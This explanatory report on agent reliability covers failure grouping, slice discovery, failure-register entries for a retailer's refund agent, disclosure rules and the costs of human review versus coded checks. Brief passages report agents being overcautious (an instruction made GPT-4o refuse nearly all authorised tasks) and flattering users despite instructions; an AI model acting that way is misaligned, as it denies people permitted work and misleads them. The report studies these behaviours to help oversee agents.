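ProbeAgent's siblings also all keep the suspected condition. An agent that never sends a confirmation email after a refund would repeat that error in every sibling, whatever condition the explanation named. The retailer can check for this by pairing each two-payment test with a copy in which the customer paid for the same order with one card. If the agent repeatedly gets the copies right and the originals wrong, the payment methods are very probably the cause.

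Some tests are faulty. Huang and colleagues checked 20 environments by hand and found that six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. A developer should read some of the failed runs before trusting the result.

### Grouping the failures ProbeAgent finds

Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 configurations, each a combination of a model and a harness. ProbeAgent sorted the failures into 565 groups with similar causes and wrote a description of each group. It kept a description only if a model judged that it fitted every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it, which left 536 descriptions. One covers eight failures in which the agent successfully transferred a case to a person and then skipped the closing steps the task still required.

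Two annotators checked the descriptions of 30 failures. For each failure, they judged the description ProbeAgent had assigned and a similar one from another group, without knowing which was which. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the others. This is good evidence that the descriptions are accurate and fairly specific, although the sample was small.

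The 565 groups of failures aren't evidence that the failures recur. About 64% of the groups contain a single failure, and only 28.5% are linked to any sibling test. Only 33 have results that meet the standard for agent behaviour. A developer who used the groups' descriptions to fill a failure register would still have to test most of them.

### Searching labelled data for weak groups

Slice discovery works in the other direction, starting with many cases that someone has already marked right or wrong and searching them for groups, called slices, that have a high error rate and something recognisable in common. If the cases come with a table of attributes, a program can try combinations of those attributes. The retailer's order records have such a table, and a search would probably find the two-payment refunds if the table included the number of payment methods.

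An automated search can try thousands of combinations of properties, so it needs the safeguards against chance even more than a person testing 40 candidates does. SliceLine, a search program, found a group of the document questions with a 93% error rate, defined by a combination of three properties. None of the 41 properties that Repantis and colleagues tested on those questions passed their checks.

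Images and free text don't come with a table of attributes. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) addressed this for images and medical recordings with *Domino*, which converts each input into an embedding using a model that also embeds text. It then groups inputs that have similar embeddings and similar errors, and looks for the phrase whose embedding best matches each group. They tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known group on which the model being evaluated did badly. Domino found the known group in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35% of settings.

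Hua, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, adapted the idea to text classifiers. To explain a group, they checked which of 38 features, including negation, sentence length and the presence of a date, were unusually common in it.

### What people read into a discovered group

A developer can't do much with a group until someone has described what its members share. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people describe such groups correctly. They trained a model to recognise objects in photographs and prepared 60 groups of images. Domino produced 20 of the groups, a similar program called PlaneSpot produced 20, and the other 20 were random selections of the model's errors, for comparison.

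Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups, without knowing where the groups came from. For each group, they saw up to 20 images and described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then found other images that fitted each of the 180 descriptions and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the same type of object in general.

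They found enough matching images to check 136 of the descriptions, and 51% of those were correct. Accuracy was 73% for descriptions based on Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino therefore helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its groups were still wrong.

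Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when a group looked consistent. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in one of the programs' groups were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of those groups. The three participants who saw each group all described it in the same way for only 25% of the programs' groups, and gave three different descriptions for 30%.

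Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs mislead people because they look for errors. A program may group 20 images of trains in snow, most of which the model got wrong, and leave out many other snowy images that the model got right. The description "trains in snow" would fit every image in the group, but the model might do no worse on snow than on anything else. The remedy, which the retailer's reader used, is to find all the cases that meet the condition, including the successes.

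### Starting from a condition instead

This is easy when the condition is a field in a database, but harder when it depends on meaning, such as "the customer is asking on behalf of someone else". Keyword searches miss many such cases. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a search for the word "location" found only 6% of hotel reviews about location. A longer list of keywords, written after the researchers had studied many of the reviews, found 65%.

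Their alternative is semantic slicing. A person states a condition in ordinary language, and a language model decides whether each case in the dataset meets it. Because the model doesn't select cases by whether they contain errors, the resulting group is a fairer test of the condition. Yang and colleagues tried this on 26 groups with known members. The best version averaged an F1 score of 75.9%. F1 combines the share of selected cases that belong to the group with the share of the group that the model found. Seven of the groups had significantly worse results than the rest of their dataset. Semantic slicing identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other.

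Labeling 6,000 comments for one condition cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers. But the method did badly on some small groups. Comments that referred to men made up 2.5% of one dataset, and the version with the best average had an F1 score of 11% on them. Refunds make up a similar share of the retailer's traffic, so the retailer would need to check the labels before relying on them.

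Labelling mistakes make a weak group look stronger than it is. Suppose the retailer had no payment records, and a model had to use customers' messages to predict which orders had two payment methods. If half of the refunds it selected were actually ordinary requests, the error rate in the selected group would be about 17% (half of 30% plus half of 4.5%). Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* by estimating how accurate the labels are and using that to calculate the true error rate, which would be 30% in this example. The simple version of the correction assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the tested model's errors, but they found that this isn't always true. An unclear message, for instance, might lead both the labelling model and the agent to make mistakes.

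A search for weaknesses can also use conditions chosen in advance from a description of the system's operating domain. In tests of pedestrian detection, the conditions include a person's age and how much of the person is hidden from view. This avoids having to work out what a group of cases has in common, but the search can't find a weakness that involves a condition missing from the list.

### Other recent methods

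Several newer methods try to combine open-ended search with a check on the result. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to suggest weaknesses in object-detection programs, links each suggestion to specific parts of the images, and tests it statistically. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to pick the examples it classifies with the least confidence, and a person labels whether each belongs to the suspected failure group. In tests on online comments, this method needed only 2% to 10% of the available labels to perform about as well as with all of them. Groups with distinctive vocabulary, such as comments about Christians, were easy to learn, but groups based on readers' reactions, such as comments that people disagreed with, could take more than 1,000 labels.

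In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that a description written by a separate model may have little to do with why the tested model failed. They work with models that first identify named concepts, such as "dark skin" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and base their answer only on those concepts. They can change one concept at a time and see whether the answer changes, which is much closer to testing what caused the failure. Ordinary language models don't work through a fixed list of concepts, so the method doesn't transfer directly to agents built on them.

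Some of the later work does not check whether people end up with correct beliefs. In the user study for *HiBug2* (2025), four specialists compared it with an earlier version, and all preferred HiBug2 on every criterion. One criterion was whether the groups matched their expectations of where a model would fail, but a group can match those expectations and still be wrong.

These methods were also developed mainly for programs that label images or short texts. A retailer can still state a condition and measure every case that meets it, but the condition would have to apply to whole traces, not just the customer's message.

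## Writing a failure region down

After testing the two-payment refunds on a fresh week's cases, the retailer's reader could record the finding in the failure register as "Struggles with complex refunds". That is true, but colleagues can do almost nothing with it. A programmer can't turn "complex" into a test on an order, and a manager can't schedule employees to review those refunds without a way to count them. When a new version of the model is released, nobody can tell whether it has fixed the problem, because there is no earlier figure to compare. Two people who read the entry may also picture different refunds, much as the students in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues often described the same group of images differently.

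### A complete entry

A useful entry for the same region might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The customer asks for a refund, and the payment record shows two payment methods for the order. A discount code does not count as a payment method. |
| Examples inside | Gift card and credit card, one jacket returned: the agent sent the whole sum to the credit card. Two credit cards, whole order returned: the agent split the refund correctly. (Links to both traces.) |
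| Examples just outside | One credit card and a discount code. An exchange, with no refund, on a two-payment order. (Links to both traces.) |
| Error rate | Week of 9 November 2026: 60 wrong of 200 (30%), every case checked. Week of 16 November 2026: 9 wrong of 30 (30%, 95% interval 17% to 48%), fresh sample. All other requests: 4.5%. |
| Versions | Agent release 31, with the model, instructions and refund tool listed in its release notes. |
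| Consequence | Money can go to the wrong payment method, so that store credit leaves the company as cash. The agent cannot recall a refund it has sent. |
| Treatment | For now, an employee reviews the proposed refund. A coded rule for the split is in preparation. |
| Trigger | When the agent calls the refund tool, software counts the payment methods on the order and holds the refund if there are two or more. |
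| Owner | Head of payment operations. |
| Closes when | The agent, unaided, proposes a wrong refund in no more than 11 of 200 fresh cases. |

The condition has to be clear enough that someone who never met its author would sort orders the same way the author would. It refers to the payment record because customers may not mention how they paid, and it covers discount codes because two people could reasonably disagree about how to sort orders that use them.

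Examples clarify cases that the wording leaves unclear, and those just outside the region are often the most helpful. An order paid for with one card and a discount code is a more useful example than a question about opening hours, because it looks much more like a two-payment order. For the same reason, Huang and colleagues check each of ProbeAgent's descriptions against up to 15 similar failures from other groups. The entry also includes a refund that the agent got right, as a reminder that the region contains 140 correct refunds a week.

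An error rate needs a sample size because three errors in ten cases also make 30%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. The entry reports the two weeks separately because only the second was an independent test. A register can likewise separate suspected regions from tested ones. In a catalog of 206 records on the reliability of coding agents, Jarmak lists 13 research leads separately from the 193 practices that passed an admission check.

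The date and versions show which agent the figures describe. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that organisations decide in advance which changes call for a review, including model updates and changes to tools. If each entry lists its versions, the person doing that review can see which error rates need to be measured again.

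Links to the traces let a sceptical colleague check the claim. Jarmak points out that in a large organisation the evidence a reviewer needs will not exist unless the surrounding system records it. If the retailer deletes its traces after a month, it should keep copies of the ones the register links to.

The consequence belongs in the entry because an error rate alone doesn't show which region matters most. The treatment and trigger connect the entry to the software. Huang and colleagues record where in the task each error occurs, which helps in placing a trigger. Here the trigger has to act after the agent has opened the payment record but before any money moves.

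The trigger can also differ from the condition. In this entry, the trigger includes orders with three payment methods, which the condition leaves out because none appeared in either week. Holding such orders is an easy precaution, but the retailer has no evidence yet that the agent handles them badly.

The owner is someone with the authority to change the treatment. A temporary review can continue for years if nobody has the job of ending it. Writing the closing result in advance keeps people from declaring the problem solved after one good week. For example, 11 errors in 200 cases would put the top of the 95% interval for the error rate just below 10%.

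### How wide to draw the region

The retailer could have chosen a narrower or a wider condition. Suppose 120 of the 200 refunds are on orders paid with both a gift card and a credit card, and the agent gets 45 of those 120 wrong. Suppose also that the retailer handles 1,000 refunds a week in total, and the agent gets 4.5% of the other 800 wrong, which is its ordinary error rate.

| Condition | Refunds a week | Errors | Refunds the agent gets right | Error rate |
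|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift card and credit card | 120 | 45 | 75 | 37.5% |
| Any two payment methods | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| All refunds | 1,000 | 96 | 904 | 9.6% |

The narrow condition has the highest error rate, but it misses 15 of the 60 errors. The 80 refunds it leaves out go wrong 19% of the time, about four times the ordinary rate, so they belong in the region.

Widening the condition to all refunds would catch 36 more errors, but it would also bring in 764 refunds that the agent handles correctly, about 21 for each extra error. This is easy to miss because the overall error rate for refunds is 9.6%, more than twice the rate for other requests, which could make "all refunds" look like a failure region. A developer deciding whether to widen a condition should therefore check the error rate among the cases that widening would add.

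The best width for a region also depends on how its cases are handled. If employees review every case, each unnecessary review wastes their time. But a coded rule that divides a refund according to the payment record would also give the right answer for an order paid with one card, so the retailer could run it on every refund.

The number of test cases limits how finely a developer can divide a region. The 30 fresh refunds would include only about 18 with a gift card and a credit card and 12 with other combinations, too few to estimate either error rate well. Huang and colleagues also had to decide how finely to divide groups of failures. A chain of similar pairs can link failures that have little in common, so ProbeAgent splits a group until its members are clearly more like each other than like anything outside it. This splitting raised agreement between ProbeAgent's descriptions and a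 model's judgments from 78.0% to 91.8%.

### Comparison with failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have kept similar records since the late 1940s, when the US military introduced failure mode and effects analysis. A team goes through a product or process step by step, listing how each step could fail, what would happen if it did, what might cause the failure and what would catch it. In the traditional version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

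The team often does this before the product exists, so it can consider serious failures that have never happened. A failure register starts from observed errors, so it can give measured frequencies but leaves out failures nobody has seen. The retailer could use both by asking what might go wrong at each step of a refund and adding the answers to its list of suspected regions.

The team should be wary of multiplying the scores, however, because they are ordinal, which means they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose the retailer gives the two-payment refunds 4 for severity, 6 for frequency and 8 for detection, for a product of 192. A rare error that sends one customer's address to another gets 9, 2 and 8, for a product of 144, so the refunds take priority. If the team had numbered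 the same two levels of severity 3 and 10 instead of 4 and 9, the products would be 144 and 160, and the privacy error would take priority, even though the team's view of how serious each error was would be the same.

In 2019, a joint handbook from American and German car industry associations replaced the product of the scores with a table that assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority. The retailer can often avoid scores. For example, it can multiply its sixty errors a week by the average cost of an error to get a weekly cost.

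Dayos, a software company and a case study in IMDA's framework, sorted its internal IT tickets into tiers by scoring them on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles the lowest tier, about 60% of tickets, without an engineer. An engineer must approve its proposed fixes for another 30%, and it doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The scores don't account for how often the agent gets a type of ticket wrong. If it did badly on one kind of access request in the lowest tier, it would keep handling those requests without an engineer until a user objected or a periodic audit found the problem.

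### From model cards to system cards

People outside the team, such as customers, business clients and regulators, may also need to know about a failure region. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed a standard way to tell them: a short document that accompanies a trained model and states its intended uses, how its developers tested it and its limitations. The paper recommends reporting results separately for different groups of people and for conditions such as lighting, because an average can hide poor performance for one group or condition.

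That works well for a model with one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to list the relevant conditions. The largest AI companies now publish system cards, longer documents that cover a model or product together with its safeguards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for fairness, invented facts, resistance to attempts to bypass its restrictions, and dangerous abilities such as hacking. These subjects are important, but a retailer would learn little from them about how the agent handles split refunds.

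A model's supplier may be unable to provide that information. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents. Its developer cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model, so neither sees the whole agent. If the retailer used such a platform, only the retailer would have the payment records that reveal the region.

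### What developers of agents publish

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) compiled *The AI Agent Index*, the first public database of deployed agents. They found plenty of published information about what the agents could do but little about safety or risk management.

The next edition, by Staufer and colleagues, covered 30 widely used agents in more depth, with a cutoff at the end of 2025. Seven experts searched public documents for 45 kinds of information about each agent. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. The share missing was 66% for business platforms, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat products.

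Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about outside testing. Only four had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model isn't enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and rules. Nine agents had capability test scores, often without any safety results.

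These figures measure what developers publish, and some may have tested much more than they disclosed. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct the findings, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The safety entries also concern matters such as guardrails and outside testing, so they are only indirect evidence of how many developers publish the conditions under which their agents fail.

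IMDA's framework includes an example of more specific disclosure. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, trains its customers' recruiters to watch for cases where its agents may misread an unusual career path or have too little data about a candidate. Recruiters can recognise these situations and look more closely. But the case study gives no error rates, so they can't tell how much extra care each situation deserves.

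### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed binding rules, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside both groups.

The provider of a high-risk system must give instructions to the organisations that use it. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to include the system's accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. A tested failure region is one such circumstance. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for specific groups of people. The article doesn't require a separate error rate for each failure region, but it requires the information to be complete, correct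 and clear, and a description like "struggles with complex cases" doesn't meet that requirement.

Providers must also prepare technical documentation that lets authorities judge whether the system complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* calls for the system's version, test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, performance limitations, foreseeable unintended outcomes and a description of later changes. A provider with a good failure register would already have some of this material.

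These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. Small and medium-sized companies could already submit simplified technical documentation, and the regulation extends that option to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps.

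A new provision requires a firm to disclose "known limitations and failure modes" to any company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system by adapting the firm's AI system. Authorities will be able to fine firms that fail to do so. But a firm can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in its terms that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations document a system's knowledge limits, how people will use and oversee its output, and how far test results apply beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. It doesn't prescribe a format for this documentation.

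Singapore's framework is also guidance. It launched on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's government announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). An update on 20 May added case studies and responses to industry feedback, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

IMDA recommends teaching employees who oversee an agent about its common failure modes, such as relying on an outdated policy. It recommends telling customers that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, what they should check and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Its specific advice on customers does not include failure modes.

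### Whether to publish known failures

The best reason to publish is that other people can act on the information. A business client who knows that an agent mishandles two-payment refunds can send those refunds to its own employees. Other developers can check for the same weakness, which may be common because nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They would still have to run their own tests, because a failure region also depends on the software around the model. Publication also makes it harder for a company to advertise only its best scores.

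But some readers will want to exploit the weakness. Anyone who learns that the retailer's agent sends whole refunds to the credit card can pay mostly with a gift card and the rest with a credit card, then return the goods to turn store credit into cash. A thief can launder a stolen gift card the same way. Secrecy gives limited protection, because a customer who has received one wrong refund already knows it can happen. Still, there is little reason to publicize the method before the retailer has a treatment in place.

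Security researchers often handle this problem by reporting a flaw privately and publishing details after the developer has had time to fix it. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had a programme for receiving or rewarding such reports. Delaying publication also makes sense for a failure region that people could exploit, but less so for one that harms users without being exploitable, such as poor assessments of people with unusual careers, because users need the warning most while the problem remains.

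Liability is harder to deal with. A dated entry shows that a company knew about an error, and a customer's lawyer could use it if the company did nothing. Employees who expect outsiders to read the register may also write vaguer entries, which would be less useful for preventing errors. But the errors continue whether or not anyone writes them down, and the traces and complaints may prove that the company knew anyway. An entry could also help to show that the company acted responsibly, if it names an owner and records that the error was handled promptly.

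The retailer doesn't have to publish the whole entry. The employees who review refunds need the condition, the examples and the usual mistake. A business client would also need the error rate, date and versions. The retailer could send customers a confirmation email listing the amount returned to each payment method and ask them to report any mistake. This would let them check the refund without revealing how to exploit the agent.

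## Choosing between explicit handling and human review

The register entry for the two-payment refunds calls for an employee to review them for now and for a coded rule to take over later. Whether this plan is sensible depends on how much the errors cost and how much it costs to prevent them.

### The cost of a review and the cost of an error

Suppose a review costs the retailer $6 of an employee's time, and a wrong refund costs $40 on average. If the agent is right with probability *p*, letting it act costs (1 − *p*) × $40 per case. Escalating costs $6, provided the employee always gets the refund right. In general, if a review costs *c* and an error costs *w*, escalation is cheaper when

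*c* < (1 − *p*) × *w*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *c*/*w*

For the retailer, the break-even success rate is 1 − 6/40, or 85%. The agent gets 70% of the two-payment refunds right, so those should go to an employee. Reviewing all 200 costs $1,200 a week, while leaving them to the agent costs $2,400 in errors. The agent gets 95.5% of the other 9,800 requests right, well above the break-even rate. Reviewing them would cost $58,800 a week and prevent only $17,600 in errors.

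The fresh sample of 30 refunds gave an interval of 52% to 83% for the agent's true success rate. The whole interval is below 85%, so the retailer can decide without a larger sample.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the same rule in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) for an agent that estimates its own chance of being right. If the estimates are accurate, the threshold 1 − *c*/*w* gives the lowest expected cost. A consistent bias in either direction raises the cost. An agent that overestimates itself by 10 points will act on a case it has an 80% chance of getting right, accepting an expected error cost of $8 to save a $6 review. One that underestimates itself by 10 points will escalate a case it has a 90% chance of getting right, spending $6 on review to avoid an expected error cost of $4. Most of the models they tested misjudged their accuracy, but a developer who has measured a region's error rate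 doesn't need the agent's estimate.

The proof assumes known, fixed costs, but a mistake on a $15 order usually costs less than one on a $1,500 order. Review is worthwhile when an error would cost more than $20 at the 30% error rate, or more than about $133 at the ordinary rate of 4.5%. The retailer could therefore let the agent handle the smallest split refunds and have an employee review the most expensive ordinary ones. It should also expect the $40 average to rise if customers discover they can turn store credit into cash.

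### When reviewers miss errors

In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model, review is perfect by definition, because the human's preference counts as the right answer. A real employee will approve some wrong refunds. If reviewers correct a share *r* of the agent's errors, escalation pays only when

*c* < (1 − *p*) × *r* × *w*

At *r* = 0.5, employees correct 30 of the 60 wrong refunds. The reviews cost $1,200 and the other 30 errors cost another $1,200, so the retailer spends $2,400 a week, the same as it would lose without review. At *r* = 0.8, it saves $720 a week. Escalation now saves money only when accuracy is below 1 − *c*/(*r* × *w*). This threshold is 85% with perfect reviewers, about 81% at *r* = 0.8, and 70% at *r* = 0.5.

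Reviewers can also change correct refunds by mistake. If they do this to 2% of the 140 correct refunds, they add about three errors a week, at a cost of $112. A region can therefore have a high error rate and still be a poor candidate for review. The retailer needs to measure how often its own employees catch the mistake before relying on them.

### What a coded rule saves

Suppose it costs $3,000 to build the coded rule that divides the refund, and the rule gets 98% of these refunds right, leaving four errors a week.

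| Treatment | Reviews a week | Errors left a week | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0 | 60 | $2,400 |
| Review that corrects half the errors | 200 | 30 | $2,400 |
| Perfect review | 200 | 0 | $1,200 |
| Coded rule | 0 | 4 | $160, after $3,000 to build |

The rule saves $2,240 a week compared with the agent alone and pays for itself in about nine days. It saves $1,040 a week compared with perfect review, for a payback period of just under three weeks. Having employees also review the rule's output would be a mistake, since it would cost $1,200 a week to prevent $160 in errors.

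The result depends heavily on volume. The rule saves $5.20 per refund over perfect review, so it needs about 577 refunds to recover its cost. A region with five cases a week would take more than two years to reach that number, and by then the retailer may have changed its refund policy or its agent.

### Forms of explicit handling

A coded rule is only one kind of explicit handling, and the alternatives fail in different ways.

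| Treatment | What it needs | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Coded rule | A correct treatment that someone can state, and records containing the facts it uses | It gets an unforeseen kind of case wrong every time, or goes out of date |
| Added instruction | A model that follows the instruction reliably | The model ignores it, or applies it too widely |
| Automatic check | A test that distinguishes right actions from wrong ones, and a next step for blocked actions | It blocks correct actions or misses the errors the agent makes |
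| Stronger model | A problem caused by limited ability, not missing information | It makes the same errors at a higher price |
| Refusal or narrower operating domain | Another channel that can serve the customer | It moves the work elsewhere and annoys people |

**Coded rules.** *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates airline and retail service policies into Datalog, a language for logical rules, and enforces them outside the model. This blocked actions with wrong refund details, incomplete item lists, or missing customer consent. Code can check refund details against the order's records, but consent is harder to check because it depends on what the customer meant. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that searching for words like "yes" or "confirm" will miss customers who clearly approve using different words. They suggest having a separate model judge consent.

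**Added instructions.** Adding a sentence to the agent's instructions takes almost no effort, so developers often try it first. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) warn in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that this gives little assurance the model will comply. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models by asking for short essays that obeyed 10 to 160 rules at once, such as including or avoiding certain words. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), by 80 rules almost every answer broke at least one, however the rules were presented. Compliance with any single rule can still be much higher. A model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would produce a perfect answer less than 2% of the time. But for a refund rule, even 95% is worse than the 98% that code achieves.

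The kind of instruction matters too. In a trial of a deployed agent that helps people reflect, *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) found that rules that could be checked by counting, such as length limits, changed the agent's behaviour, while rules about its manner had partial effects or none. Even when firmly told not to be overly agreeable, the agent praised the user in about half its turns.

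An instruction can also make an agent too cautious. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on simulated personnel and server tasks, 120 of them hazardous and 24 authorised. Telling GPT-4o to pause before risky actions raised the share of hazardous tasks it blocked from 53% to 83%, but cut the authorised tasks it completed from 19 to one. Checks that ran outside the model blocked 90% of the hazardous tasks and let it complete 22 of the authorised ones. GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models improved on both measures with the instruction alone, so developers have to test the instruction on the model they use. For all seven models, though, the outside checks blocked more hazardous tasks than the instruction did.

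**Automatic checks** test the actions an agent proposes and leave the agent to do the work. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a second model reads the conversation and compares each proposed change with the company's policy. If it blocks the change, it returns the missing step to the agent, which can then try again. This raised the share of airline service tasks completed correctly in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points for three agents. Each checker ran on the same model as its agent, so the gain came from the separate check, not from a more capable model.

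A checker built on the same model may share some of the agent's misunderstandings. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that if voting agents' errors are perfectly correlated, any number of votes is no more informative than one. A comparison with the payment record avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a model's reading of the case.

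Coded checks have to avoid false alarms. *Think Before You Act* (2026) has a language model turn a service policy into code that checks the agent's proposed database changes. The first version wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct airline changes as violations. The model then revised the code using up to 16 logged changes that the code had flagged, along with the records it had read. False alarms fell to 1.4% on tasks not used for the revision. At those rates, the retailer's 140 correct split refunds a week would produce about two false alarms instead of about 16.

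**Stronger models.** A stronger model that costs an extra $1 per request pays for itself if it reduces the error rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. It can easily do that in a region where the agent is wrong 30% of the time, if the errors come from faulty reasoning. It won't help with the two jackets, because only the customer knows which one to refund.

**Refusals.** *AI Agent Systems* (2026) says that cautious policies reduce risk but make an agent less useful, while permissive ones make it more useful but riskier. A retailer whose agent refuses split refunds in chat still owes its customers the money. If they phone instead, an employee has to start over, which probably costs more than reviewing a refund the agent has prepared. Refusal makes more sense for requests the retailer never intended the agent to handle, such as legal advice.

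### What favours software and what favours a person

The choice depends mainly on whether anyone can state the correct treatment in advance. The retailer can write a rule for dividing a refund between a gift card and a credit card. When customers say a damaged wedding dress ruined the day, it can recognise many of the messages and send them to someone with discretion over compensation, because it can't specify in advance how to answer every one.

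A person also adds more when they know something the agent doesn't. For example, an employee might phone a warehouse to ask whether a returned parcel arrived. For a split refund, the employee sees the same payment record as the agent, so they can only contribute better judgment or more careful arithmetic, and code is better at arithmetic.

Delays caused by review also cost money. If each delayed refund costs the retailer another $6 in follow-up messages and lost goodwill, the cost of escalation doubles to $12. The break-even success rate then falls to 70%, the same as the agent's, so even perfect review saves nothing. When an agent blocks fraudulent payments in under a second, a person can usually review its decisions only afterwards.

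Errors are more serious when an action can't be undone, which is a reason to stop before the agent takes it. However, Lin and colleagues point out that the case with the highest risk isn't always the best one to escalate. Two cases may be equally likely to fail even though a person could easily rescue one and could do nothing about the other. In the cost rule, they have the same *p* but a different *r*.

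Sometimes a law or company policy requires human review regardless of the calculation. European data protection law, for example, restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An ordinary refund is unlikely to qualify, but closing a customer's account for suspected fraud might. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that such requirements belong in the system's configuration, where they apply every time, rather than being left for the model to infer from the wording of a request. Fairness can also justify human review, for instance when a rule based on past cases would treat unusual customers badly. The retailer should still check that its employees treat those customers better.

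### Combining treatments

Developers can often use a rule for the common case and have a person review the rest. Suppose the retailer first writes a simpler rule that covers only refunds to a gift card and a credit card, which make up 120 of the 200. At 98% accuracy, the rule makes two or three errors a week, which cost about $96. Employees review the other 80 refunds for $480. The total of $576 is less than half the cost of reviewing all 200.

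Whether to review those 80 depends on how many errors the reviewers correct. The agent gets 15 of the 80 wrong, which would cost $600 a week. If the employees correct 80% of these errors, they save $480, which is exactly what their reviews cost, so the retailer gains nothing. The full 200 would still be worth reviewing at that rate, because the agent gets gift card refunds wrong much more often.

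A rule can also send the cases it handles badly to human review. Suppose all four of the full rule's weekly errors involve expired gift cards, and ten refunds a week involve such cards. The rule can send those ten to an employee. Reviewing them costs $60 and, if the employee makes no mistakes, prevents $160 in errors.

Another combination uses an automated check to choose which cases a person reviews. A perfect check that sent only the 60 wrong refunds to a reviewer would reduce the cost of review from $1,200 to $360 a week. Such a check is a poor fit for split refunds, because code that can detect a wrong division can also calculate the right one. It is better suited to work that is easier to check than to do, such as rescheduling a delivery around several constraints.

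Review can also be temporary. While a programmer builds the rule, employees who review refunds prevent errors and produce correct answers for testing the rule. Even with perfect reviewers, review costs more than it saves once the agent gets fewer than 30 of 200 refunds wrong. The retailer might therefore end the reviews well before the region meets the register's closing condition of 11 errors in 200.

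### Learning to defer

The cost rule assigns one catch rate to the whole region, but employees may be good at some refunds and poor at others. Learning to defer trains a program to route cases by these differences. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced it with the example of a program that looks for melanoma and can pass a patient to a doctor. If the program is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, an ordinary reject option will pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty.

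Let *h* be the probability that the human is right. Deferring then costs *c* + (1 − *h*) × *w*, and it beats letting the agent act when

*h* − *p* > *c*/*w*

For the retailer, an employee has to be more than 15 percentage points more accurate than the agent. On the split refunds, employees therefore have to get more than 85% right. If they correct exactly half of the agent's errors, they reach exactly 85% and fall just short. The reject option is the special case in which the human is equally reliable on every input, and Madras and colleagues prove that the two training goals are then equivalent.

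During training, the program is scored on its own decision when it answers and on the human's when it defers. Madras and colleagues tested this on data about criminal defendants and patients. They simulated the human decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain. One simulated human had information the program lacked but made many random mistakes about younger defendants, and was less accurate overall than the program. The program learned to defer more often on older defendants, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the program or the human alone.

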